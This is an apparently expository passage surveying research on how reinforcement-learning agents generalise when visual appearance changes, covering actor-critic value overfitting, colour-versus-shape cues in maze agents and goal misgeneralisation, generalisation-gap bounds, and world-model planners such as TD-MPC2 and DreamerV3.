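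Raileanu and Fergus also tested three simulated control tasks with videos playing in the background, using different videos for training and testing. DAAC and IDAAC got higher returns than PPO and PPG with the new videos. Only the background changed between training and testing, so these results are better evidence about appearance than the Procgen scores. But the paper reports only test returns for these tasks, so DAAC and IDAAC may simply have learned the tasks better.

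DAAC's lead over PPG is not secure. In a later comparison, *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) used the same settings for every game and measured 136.7 for DAAC and 160.3 for PPG on unseen levels. They say the original DAAC results used different settings for each game, although the appendix by Raileanu and Fergus lists a single set.

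### When value learning helps the policy

PPG complicates the argument because it deliberately puts value information into the policy network. After every 32 policy updates, it trains the policy network to predict value, with a penalty for changing the action probabilities. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. A single-network version did almost as well, provided that value gradients reached the shared layers only during this periodic training. This suggests that policy and value updates interfere with each other, and that value information is useful. They measured learning speed, not performance on unseen levels, but the table above shows that PPG also does well on those. *DNA* (2022) is similar, with separate networks and a distinct phase that transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy.

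Moon and colleagues agree that value functions memorise. They checked whether an update that improves the value estimate for one image also tends to improve it for others, and found that this happened less as the number of training levels grew. Their remedy, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), still uses a single shared encoder. It holds the value estimates steady while the policy learns, then trains them less often and on much more experience. DCPG scored 184.5 on unseen levels, against 160.3 for PPG.

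The gain could have come from better advantages rather than better features. Moon and colleagues tested this by adding a separate value network to compute the advantages, so the delayed value function only trained the policy's encoder. This version still did better than PPG on unseen levels in the four games they show. Value learning can therefore give the policy features that generalise, at least when each round of training draws on enough varied experience.

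### What the actor and critic encoders store

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measures the information in the encoders' outputs using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Z$ be the encoder's output for an image, $Z'$ its output one step later, $L$ the training level, $V$ the return still to come and $A$ the action. The table shows how four measures changed in Procgen when PPO used separate encoders instead of a shared one.

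| Measure | What it captures | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Which training level the image comes from | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Which action led from one image to the next | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Whether two images are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The study covered PPO, PPG and DCPG on all sixteen Procgen games, and also included four simulated control tasks with video distractors. The first row fits the explanation by Raileanu and Fergus, since the critic's encoder came to hold more information about the level and the actor's less. Garcin and colleagues also prove that

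$$\text{generalisation gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the output of the actor's encoder, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and no value exceeds $D/2$ in size. With 200 levels and values of at most 10, the limit is $2\sqrt{I(Z_A;L)}$. Cutting the level information by 20% lowers this limit by only about 11%, and the actual gap may be far below it.

An intervention by Garcin and colleagues gives stronger support. They added MICo, a training objective that arranges an encoder's features according to differences in value, to the actor of PPO with separate encoders. The actor's encoder then kept 85% of the available level information, up from 52%. Adding MICo to the actor generally lowered performance across the algorithms they tested.

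The second row of the table complicates the explanation, because the actor's encoder held 37% more value information after the separation even though no value gradients reached it. Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase to the data. The critic still influences the policy through the advantages, and the policy came to collect images that contain more information about the return. The actor's encoder kept about the same fraction of this information, 89% before the separation and 90% after. Value information is therefore not always a sign of overfitting. A visible goal nearby predicts a high return on any level, whereas a black background does so only on some levels.

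Level information doesn't reliably predict performance either. The actor's encoder in PPG kept 70% of the available level information with a shared network and 76% with separate ones, compared with 65% for shared PPO, yet PPG does much better on unseen levels. Garcin and colleagues suggest that PPG's large, varied batches favour value information that holds across levels. Their measure also can't separate scenery from layout, because an encoder can recognise a level by its layout.

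Garcin and colleagues found that PPO with fully separate networks did better than shared PPO on both training and unseen levels, even when the shared network had four times as many weights. Cobbe and colleagues had found that separation hurt. The training schedule may explain the difference. The separate version made one pass over each batch for the actor and nine for the critic, while the shared version made three for both, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. Garcin and colleagues also found that predicting the advantage did not noticeably change performance, which casts doubt on that part of IDAAC.

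### Telling only the critic which level it is on

In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) kept a shared encoder for Procgen but gave each of the 200 training levels its own final layer for estimating value. The policy never received the level number. This design is close to what the two-level example calls for. Averaged over the sixteen games, the score on unseen levels rose by 40.8%.

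Raileanu and Fergus's explanation would predict a gain because the encoder no longer has to identify the level for the critic. Liu and colleagues instead attribute the gain to the advantages. In the example, the critic can now predict 9 and 5 instead of 7, so it no longer discourages the correct action on the blue level. The Procgen scores fit both explanations because they don't show what the encoder stores.

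Another experiment by Liu and colleagues favours the second account. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses varied terrain using sensor readings instead of images. Giving the critic the terrain number raised the average return on unseen terrains from 90.7 to 155.6 with one design and to 190.4 with another. The actor and critic were separate networks with no shared encoder, so the gain probably came from better advantage estimates. When they gave the actor the terrain number as well, performance collapsed on both training and unseen terrains.

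### Agents that act on Q-values

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value acts directly on its value estimates, so it has no separate policy to protect from overfitting in those estimates. In the example, it estimates 9 for right and 8 for left on the black level, and 5 and 4 on the blue one. Changing the level shifts each estimate by four points, while changing the action shifts it by only one, so most of the variation the network has to fit is irrelevant to the decision.

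If the background shifts both estimates equally, the agent still chooses the same action. But if the estimates are 7 for right and 6 for left, and an unfamiliar background lowers them by 3 and 1.5, they become 4 and 4.5, and the agent goes left instead. An error in the value estimates can therefore change the action directly, without reaching a policy through a shared encoder.

The experiments on actors and critics don't show how often this happens in practice. Raileanu and Fergus mention earlier work that predicted advantages in Q-learning, but they set it aside because Q-learning doesn't learn a policy directly. Garcin and colleagues studied only on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's recent experience. They left off-policy methods, which include Q-learning, to future work.

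## Whether agents follow colour, texture or shape

An agent may be able to recognise the object it has to reach by more than one cue. If every training maze contains one yellow line, and nothing else is yellow or line-shaped, the agent can find the line by colour or by shape and earn the same reward, so its training score doesn't show which cue it uses. To find out, researchers have to separate the cues, for instance by putting a yellow gem and a red line in the same maze.

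### Texture and shape in image classifiers

The best-known test of this kind comes from image classification. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these cue-conflict images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with sixteen categories to choose from. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

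$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

and all other answers drop out. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 22.1%, so it usually went by the texture.

Fine detail is often enough to label an ImageNet photograph. A network that could only combine information within patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label in its top five predictions 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on copies of the photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%, which suggests that the preference for texture came largely from the training images.

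Shape bias varies widely among newer models. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) reported a shape bias of 20% to 40% for typical networks. They raised a ResNet-50 from 34% to 90% by starting its training on blurred, pale, low-contrast images and gradually improving them, roughly as a child's eyesight develops. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) measured 60% for a large OpenCLIP model, which learned from images and captions, and found that blurring the test images raised the score further. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that ordinary encoders still classified mainly by texture on a cue-conflict set of small images, although language guidance during training moved them towards shape.

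These scores depend heavily on the test's design. Style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, compared each image with one that shared its shape and one that shared its texture, and measured which of the two the network encoded more like the original. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 encoded the shape match as closer in 2% of trials when texture filled the background, and in slightly more than half when the background was white.

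Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the ratio because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made separate shape and texture images that people could recognise easily, and measured how high each network ranked the right label. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, or almost no preference, on theirs.

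Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. It kept 83% with a three-by-three grid, so it seems to rely most on the shapes of small parts. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images on texture. Neural networks therefore don't rely mainly on texture as a general rule. They use the cues that help on their training images, and standard training on photographs favours local detail.

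### Why agents trained by reward may differ

Most of the agents in the earlier sections started from random weights and were not trained on photographs, so they can't have inherited a bias from ImageNet. Robots with pretrained encoders can inherit one, and researchers have tested whether shape bias predicts how well such encoders work. The agents' images also contain less texture than photographs. Wolff and colleagues found that shrinking photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of a Procgen image, raised shape bias because it removed fine detail. Many game objects are a single flat colour, so agents can follow their colour or shape but not their texture.

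*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested image classifiers with methods from child psychology and found that the classifiers grouped unfamiliar objects by shape more than by colour. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in an agent trained by reward. The agent was placed in a simulated room with two objects, given a single word, and rewarded for bumping into the object the word described. Some words named shapes and others named colours, but an invented word such as "dax" always went with the same kind of object, for example a black pencil. When the researchers then gave the agent the word "dax" and offered it a blue pencil and a black fork, it favoured the fork, which matched the original object in colour.

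An agent that had learned eight shape words and eight colour words chose by colour. An agent clearly chose by shape only after training on twenty shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because the pixels contain it directly, as amounts of red, green and blue, whereas the network has to work out shape from many pixels. They attribute the classifiers' preference for shape to ImageNet, which has far more categories defined by shape than by colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) fits this view, as it found that small networks trained to name objects by shape acquired a shape bias from relatively few examples. The training mix can't be the whole explanation, because Hill's agent still chose by colour after learning equal numbers of shape and colour words. A maze with a single kind of goal is also balanced, since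 the reward favours neither cue.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO in Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. For training, they replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there.

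Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it went to the wrong object but still found its way through an unfamiliar maze. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, as with the skeleton that mostly stood still against a purple background.

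Their formal definition asks what best explains the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path under a mix of agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability under a mix of policies with no goal built in. Goal misgeneralisation means that the test reward is low and that, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

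An agent that pursues yellow objects is likely to take a direct route to the gem, while an agent that wanders is unlikely to. Researchers can rarely calculate these probabilities in real games, so they look at where the agent goes and how quickly it gets there.

### A thousand agents and three colour channels

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in several training runs but didn't establish why. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause and first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished in about half of them and the gem in only about 20%.

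This weakens the original result but does not fully explain it. An agent that went to the visible object when it could see only one, and chose at random otherwise, would reach the gem first about 65% of the time, well below the observed 89%.

To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the maze at five by five squares, redrew the objects in pure colours and took out dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents. For the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first. They measured competence by episode length, since a trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach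 a goal and a random one about 96.

As before, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still went to the gem. When the line was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

The explanation lies in how a screen encodes yellow. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by its red values alone, its green values alone, or both. Here is what an agent that uses one channel would see on a black background:

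| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both objects; the line looks as it did in training | Only the gem |
| Green | Only the gem | Both objects; the line looks as it did in training |

An agent that uses the green channel in both tests would choose the gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour, and a green line over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape.

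The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, and most matched the prediction in the bottom row. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the imbalance to the textures, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. They checked this by training another 100 agents with black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

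If the channel is the cause, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They did, and the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape too.

Another result doesn't fit at all. A red line on black is visible only in the red channel, so agents trained on it should have learned to use that channel. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in the red channel, so these agents should have preferred it to a red gem, but about half of them went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation. One untested possibility is that the weights that respond to a green goal kept their arbitrary starting values because green never appeared on a goal during training,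 like the unused weights in the earlier linear example.

They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three colour channels, and looked for agents that behaved unusually. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random play when both lines had a single pure colour. A study with ten seeds has only a 2% chance of including an oddity that occurs in about 1 in 500 agents. But the researchers searched eleven tests for anything unusual, and a search that wide tends to turn up something.

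### Shape over colour in 108 agents

Brown and Young tested many more combinations of colour and shape. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, which was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which gave 96 more agents. For the tests they added green and two unfamiliar shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

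With so many results per agent, it makes sense to ask first whether they form a pattern. Nothing in training had taught the agents to choose between two new objects. Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to predict results from ratings. Each object gets a score $V$, and the chance that the agent reaches A before B is

$$P(A\text{ before }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

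A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-scoring object. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and used to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of those remaining pairs. This figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including others trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

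An agent that favours A over B and B over C usually favours A over C. This consistency doesn't show that agents recognise objects as people do, because an agent that simply moved towards the strongest signal in the red channel would also choose consistently.

Averaging the scores over all objects with a given feature shows how much that feature influences the agents. Among agents trained on a single goal, shape usually had more influence than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, which makes sense because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, mostly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond was an exception and mostly pursued red objects.

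Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young built a small model, latent policy gradients, to predict these preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object with features $\phi$ has the value

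$$V(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

and the higher its value, the more likely the agent is to reach it. The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents and describes how readily they learn each feature, and how far learning one affects another. To simulate a training stage, the model changes $w$ in the direction $S^\top\phi$ of the current goal until the goal's value gets close to a fixed level.

The second stage adds only the value that the new goal still lacks. It leaves the rest of $w$ as the first stage set it, so old preferences persist. If the new goal shares a feature with the old one, it starts with some value, so its unfamiliar feature gains less.

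The fitted strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. If learning starts from zero, training on a red cross would assign about two thirds of the value to the cross and one third to red. Training on a red diamond would assign 56% to red. These predictions agree with the two agents above, although the model was fitted to data that included them.

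Predicting the preferences of agents it wasn't fitted to is a better test of the model. When fitted only to agents trained on one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages well, with about half the error of assuming all outcomes were equally likely. A version that considered only the last goal did clearly worse. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so which goals an agent has trained on seems to matter much more than their order.

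### Why the mazes disagree

Langosco and colleagues found that agents followed colour, Brown and Young found that they followed shape, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the feature varied from one agent to the next. Differences between their setups could explain much of this disagreement.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a maze square, in pixels | As little as 2 or 3 | About 13 | 16 |
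| Training goals | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 objects in red, blue or black |
| Network | IMPALA | IMPALA | NatureCNN |
| Runs per training setup | Several | 100 or 512 | 1 |

Object size is probably the most important difference. In the largest of the original mazes, a gem or line that was still visible after shrinking covered only one to four coloured pixels, so agents had little shape to learn. In the simplified maze both shapes were visible, and many agents chose a green line over a yellow gem. Brown and Young's objects were slightly larger still.

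The particular colours and shapes matter too. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, so an agent can partly recognise a line in either colour, whereas Brown and Young's red and blue share no channel. The first two studies also compared only lines with gems. Brown and Young's results would have favoured colour if they had tested only red diamonds.

Brown and Young attribute their result to a tendency of convolutional networks to favour shape. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other maze agents and Hill's agent also used convolutional networks. No study has changed object size, colour encoding and network one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown, and the reported preferences for colour or shape are findings about particular mazes.

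### Equal training scores, different behaviour

Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it allows several solutions that do equally well in training but differ elsewhere. The linear-quadratic problem had infinitely many optimal policies on a single level, and training a real network to reach the yellow line also allows several solutions. Agents that all reach the line in about four steps may have learned to find it through red, through green or through both. Their training scores are equal, and the seed determines which solution an agent learns.

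With only a few runs, it is easy to miss that agents trained the same way can learn different solutions. If two solutions are equally common, three agents will all learn the same one a quarter of the time. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the behaviour of any single agent, such as the one that learned to pursue red diamonds.

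The choice tests change how the goal looks and also add a second object, so they aren't pure appearance shifts. A pure shift would only recolour the yellow line red. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel should find the red line as before, but one that relies on the green channel would see an empty maze and wander. If a yellow gem were added to the same maze, the second agent would walk straight to it. A single learned rule can therefore look like lost competence in one test and competent pursuit of the wrong object in another, depending on what else is in the maze.

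## What goes wrong in the agent when the appearance changes

Sometimes an agent fails simply because it can no longer detect a recoloured goal, but the link between a changed image and a low score is usually less direct. The change first shifts the encoder's output, which may or may not alter the agent's action. A wrong action may then have no effect on the score, or it may ruin the whole run.

### Where the gap comes from

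An agent's induced state policy earns the same expected return as the agent does from images, and Cherepanov and colleagues use this to show where the generalisation gap comes from. Write $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi_{\text{test}}$ for the induced policies under the training and test settings, and let $\mathcal M$ be the game played directly on the latent states, without images. The gap is then

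$$\Delta(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{train}};\mathcal M)-J(\pi_{\text{test}};\mathcal M).$$

Both policies play the same game, so the difference between them accounts for the whole gap.

The proof considers one time step, in which the renderer draws an image of the latent state and the agent picks an action from that image alone. Averaging over the possible images gives the action probabilities of the induced policy. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Acting from images and following the induced policy also start from the same distribution of states, so they produce every sequence of states and actions with the same probability. The result holds for any measure that depends only on an episode's states and actions, such as return, distance travelled or success.

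The theorem requires a reactive policy, meaning one without memory. The skeleton agents met this condition because they saw a single frame at a time. An agent with memory may act differently on two visits to the same latent state because it remembers different images, so the state alone no longer determines its action probabilities. Adding the memory to the state doesn't restore the simple formula, since the memory's contents also depend on the renderer. Even with memory, though, a new image can only affect the score by changing what the agent does, as long as the dynamics and rewards don't depend on the image.

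The theorem applies to good and bad policies alike, and it doesn't identify the states where the two policies differ. A gap of 1,000 points could come from slightly worse choices everywhere or from one disastrous choice in front of a certain kind of step.

### Small errors on a long course

Suppose an agent must clear ten obstacles to complete a course. If it clears each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it completes the course with probability $0.98^{10}=0.82$. If a new background lowers the probability per obstacle to 0.80, the chance of completing the course falls to $0.80^{10}=0.11$. A drop of 18 percentage points at each obstacle therefore becomes a drop of 71 points over the course. Longer tasks require even greater reliability at each step. Over 500 time steps, a 0.1% risk of an irreparable mistake at each step reduces the chance of success to 61%.

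The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly over the runs. If the agent instead clears every obstacle on four backgrounds out of five and none on the fifth, it still clears 80% of the obstacles but completes 80% of the runs instead of 11%. When the background stays fixed for a whole episode, researchers must work out the induced state policy for each background separately and then average the scores, because averaging the action probabilities first would predict the wrong result.

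A change in appearance can also leave an agent able to move forward but rarely able to finish. When Cherepanov and colleagues put colour and lighting filters over the skeleton game, success fell from 83% to 11% on average, while distance fell by only 12%. These success rates are similar to those on the ten-obstacle course, but episodes in the skeleton game end only when time runs out, so a failed jump delays the skeleton without ending the run.

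The skeleton can lose only about ten steps, because the best possible run covers a distance of about 500 in 500 steps and success requires 490. If an unfamiliar filter made it hesitate for three steps at each of 20 obstacles, it would lose 60 steps and cover about 440. Its distance would fall by 12%, much as in the experiment, but its success rate would drop from 100% to zero.

Most steps also require little vision, because on flat ground the agent should run right whatever the image looks like. The image matters mainly just before an obstacle. If 50 of the 500 steps require deciding whether to jump and the agent gets a fifth of those decisions wrong, it still acts correctly on 98% of steps.

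Cherepanov and colleagues also tested a policy that ignores the image and always presses right and jump together. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, far more than the trained agents did under the filters, although the penalty for constant jumping lowered its return to about −5,000. The trained agents had learned to avoid needless jumps, so they probably run into a step when a filter hides it. An agent that always jumps may clear the step by luck.

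### How far the encoding moves

A change of picture reaches the policy through the encoder, so it seems natural to measure how far the encoder's output moves. Lyu and colleagues derived their limit on the gap this way. Let $\phi(o)$ be the encoding of a training image and $\phi(o')$ the encoding of the same state after the change, and suppose that the distance between them never exceeds $\varrho$. If only the appearance changes, their bound for a fixed policy reduces to

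$$\text{gap}\ \le\ L_r\,L_\pi\,\varrho\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $L_\pi$ limits how fast the action changes as the encoding changes, and $L_r$ limits how fast the reward changes with the action. If $L_r=1$, $L_\pi=2$ and $\varrho=0.1$, the agent loses at most 0.2 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the last fraction is about 100, so the gap is at most 20 points.

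The full bound also includes terms for small differences in the dynamics and starting states, and for the limited number of training episodes. A designer can control $\varrho$, and can also lower $L_\pi$ by making the policy less sensitive to its input. Lyu and colleagues conclude that $\varrho$ is the only factor in the bound that a designer can control, although later in the paper they also suggest making the policy less sensitive.

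The bound assumes that the policy, the reward and the dynamics are all smooth, meaning that a small change in input never causes a sudden large change in output. This is reasonable for a simulated robot that can apply slightly more or less force to a joint. It suits the skeleton game badly, because the agent either jumps or doesn't, and jumping a moment too late can mean hitting the step. Lyu and colleagues show that their conclusion still holds if sudden changes are limited in size, but they acknowledge that it fails if there is no limit.

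To check that trained policies are smooth, they took pairs of images from recorded play and plotted the distance between the two actions against the distance between the two encodings. They treated the steepest slope in each plot as evidence that the slope has an upper limit. But any finite set of distinct encodings has a steepest slope, so this check could not have failed.

A more serious gap lies in the proof. It compares the actions an agent would take on the original and the changed images along the same sequence of states. In a real test, the first altered action leads to a different state, the next image shows that state, and the two runs drift apart. The method that Lyu and colleagues use for changed dynamics can fill this gap. If $L_a$ limits how fast the next state changes with the action, the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps is at most

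$$L_a L_\pi\,\varrho\,\frac{\nu^t-1}{\nu-1},$$

where $\nu$ limits how much an existing difference between two states can grow in one step of play. If $\nu=0.9$, the drift never exceeds ten times its limit after the first step. If $\nu=1.05$, it can reach 209 times that limit after 50 steps. A small $\varrho$ still guarantees a small gap in a short episode, but over a long one the guarantee can become worthless unless the task itself tends to correct errors.

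### What the encodings of trained agents show

Lyu and colleagues compared the theory with six existing methods on simulated control tasks. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps on clean images and recorded its play. They then changed the colours or replaced the background with a video, kept the states the same, and measured how far the encodings and actions moved.

On two tasks, making a two-legged walker walk and spinning an object with a finger, the results mostly fitted the theory. DrQ trains on slightly altered images and often fails in unfamiliar scenes, and its encodings and actions generally changed the most when the appearance changed. Those of SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, three methods that generalise better, changed much less on most tests. Like the proof, the measurements used the same states before and after the appearance changed, so they leave out the effects of drift.

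The walker's standing task was an exception. With changed colours and the harder videos, DrQ's encodings changed less than SVEA's and PIE-G's, but its actions changed more. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to DrQ's policy reacting more strongly to a given change in the encoding, and they conclude that the change in action is the better measure for comparing methods.

A smaller $\varrho$ is no evidence that one agent is more robust than another, unless the comparison also accounts for how their policies use the encodings. Suppose a programmer divides every number the encoder produces by ten and multiplies the weights that receive those numbers by ten. The agent behaves exactly as before, but $\varrho$ falls to a tenth of its old value and $L_\pi$ rises tenfold. The bound depends only on their product, which stays the same. In practice, too, DAAC and IDAAC had steadier features in Procgen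 but not measurably steadier actions.

Even the average change in action can miss a failure. Lyu and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 steps of play, weighting each step equally. An agent that acts normally except at the one moment when it must catch its balance would score well on this measure and still fall over.

### When the agent plans with a world model

Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts how encodings change from one step to the next. TD-MPC2, a widely used agent of this type, plans with its model every time it acts. It encodes the current image as $z_0$ and considers hundreds of possible action sequences. For each one, it predicts the encodings that would follow, using $z_{h+1}=d(z_h,a_h)$, and calculates the score

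$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H).$$

$R$ predicts the reward at each imagined step, and $Q$ estimates the return after the last step. The agent improves the action sequences over several rounds, takes the first action of one that scores well, and then plans again from the next image.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGOR* that such agents fail on two levels when the appearance changes. First, the new image moves $z_0$ outside the range of encodings the model was trained on. The model then predicts from this displaced encoding, and each faulty prediction becomes the input to the next. If each step multiplies the error by 1.5, it is 3.4 times as large after three steps and 58 times as large after ten, whereas a factor of 0.8 would shrink it. The error is therefore likely to grow only if the model exaggerates differences or behaves erratically on unfamiliar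 encodings.

Park and colleagues contrast this with agents that have no world model, in which a displaced encoding affects only a single prediction. This is true each time the agent chooses an action, but over a whole episode errors accumulate for these agents too, as on the ten-obstacle course. With planning, errors can also build up within the agent's own predictions. Even a large prediction error does no harm if it changes the scores of all the action sequences equally, because the agent still picks the same one.

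The most direct evidence comes from latent rollouts, the sequences of encodings that a world model predicts. Park and colleagues used UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, to compare rollouts for the walking task under clean, mildly changed and strongly changed images. TD-MPC2's starting encodings were scattered, and its predicted paths diverged. For an agent trained with their own method, VIGOR, the starting encodings and paths stayed close together.

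The maps show that a new appearance displaces the starting encoding, but they are weaker evidence for the second part of the explanation, that the error grows from step to step. Park and colleagues don't report that growth, and UMAP is a poor tool for judging it because it is designed to keep neighbouring points together and can distort larger distances. The error also had little room to grow, because the agents planned only three steps ahead. They tried horizons of five and ten steps on two tasks, where learning was slower but ended at similar returns. They tested these horizons only with VIGOR, so we don't know how a longer horizon affects an unmodified TD-MPC2 in an unfamiliar scene.

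### Comparing TD-MPC2 with DreamerV3

If planning with a displaced encoding is especially harmful, TD-MPC2 should do badly on changed images. Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images and tested them under seven kinds of change, including new colours, video backgrounds, different lighting and a moved camera. The table gives average returns over ten seeds for the three agents not designed to cope with such changes.

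| Agent | How it chooses actions in the test | Six control tasks | Four robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Policy, without a world model | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | Planning with a world model | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| DreamerV3 | Policy that acts on the world model's memory | 635.3 | 64.3 |

TD-MPC2 had the lowest average of the nine methods in the study on both sets of tasks. With the harder video backgrounds, its normalised score on the control tasks was only about 0.05. But it was only 4% behind DrQ-v2 on the control tasks, and the difference on the robot-arm tasks was within the margin of error. These averages therefore don't clearly show that planning errors make the drop in performance much worse. They could understate the effect, because TD-MPC2 learned the tasks faster on clean images and may have fallen from a higher score.

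DreamerV3 is a useful test because it has a world model but doesn't plan when it acts. It uses imagined rollouts only in training, to improve its policy. It had a higher average score than TD-MPC2 on both sets of tasks, and it led on all four robot-arm tasks and five of the six control tasks. On those five control tasks it averaged 709, against 590 for TD-MPC2. The exception was finger-spinning, where it scored 268 against 644, so the overall averages understate its lead on the other tasks. Park and colleagues note that DreamerV3 performs poorly on finger-spinning anyway.

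We would expect this result if planning in unfamiliar scenes were harmful. DreamerV3 also did better than DrQ-v2 on the robot-arm tasks and at least as well on the control tasks, which counts against the broader claim that agents with world models are more fragile than those without. But the comparison between DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 doesn't isolate planning, because only DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its input images, and the two agents also differ in memory, network size and image resolution.

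DreamerV3 can carry errors forward through its recurrent state, a running memory that it updates with each new image and action. An unfamiliar image can distort that memory and so affect later actions as well as the current one. Park and colleagues regard this as DreamerV3's version of the second level of failure. Suppose each image adds an error of 1 and the memory retains 90% of its earlier error. The total then levels off at 10. If the memory retained all of its earlier error, the total would reach 1,000 by the end of a 1,000-step control task. Errors could grow far more over such a task than over three steps of planning, so DreamerV3's relatively good scores suggest that its memory doesn't simply accumulate them this way.

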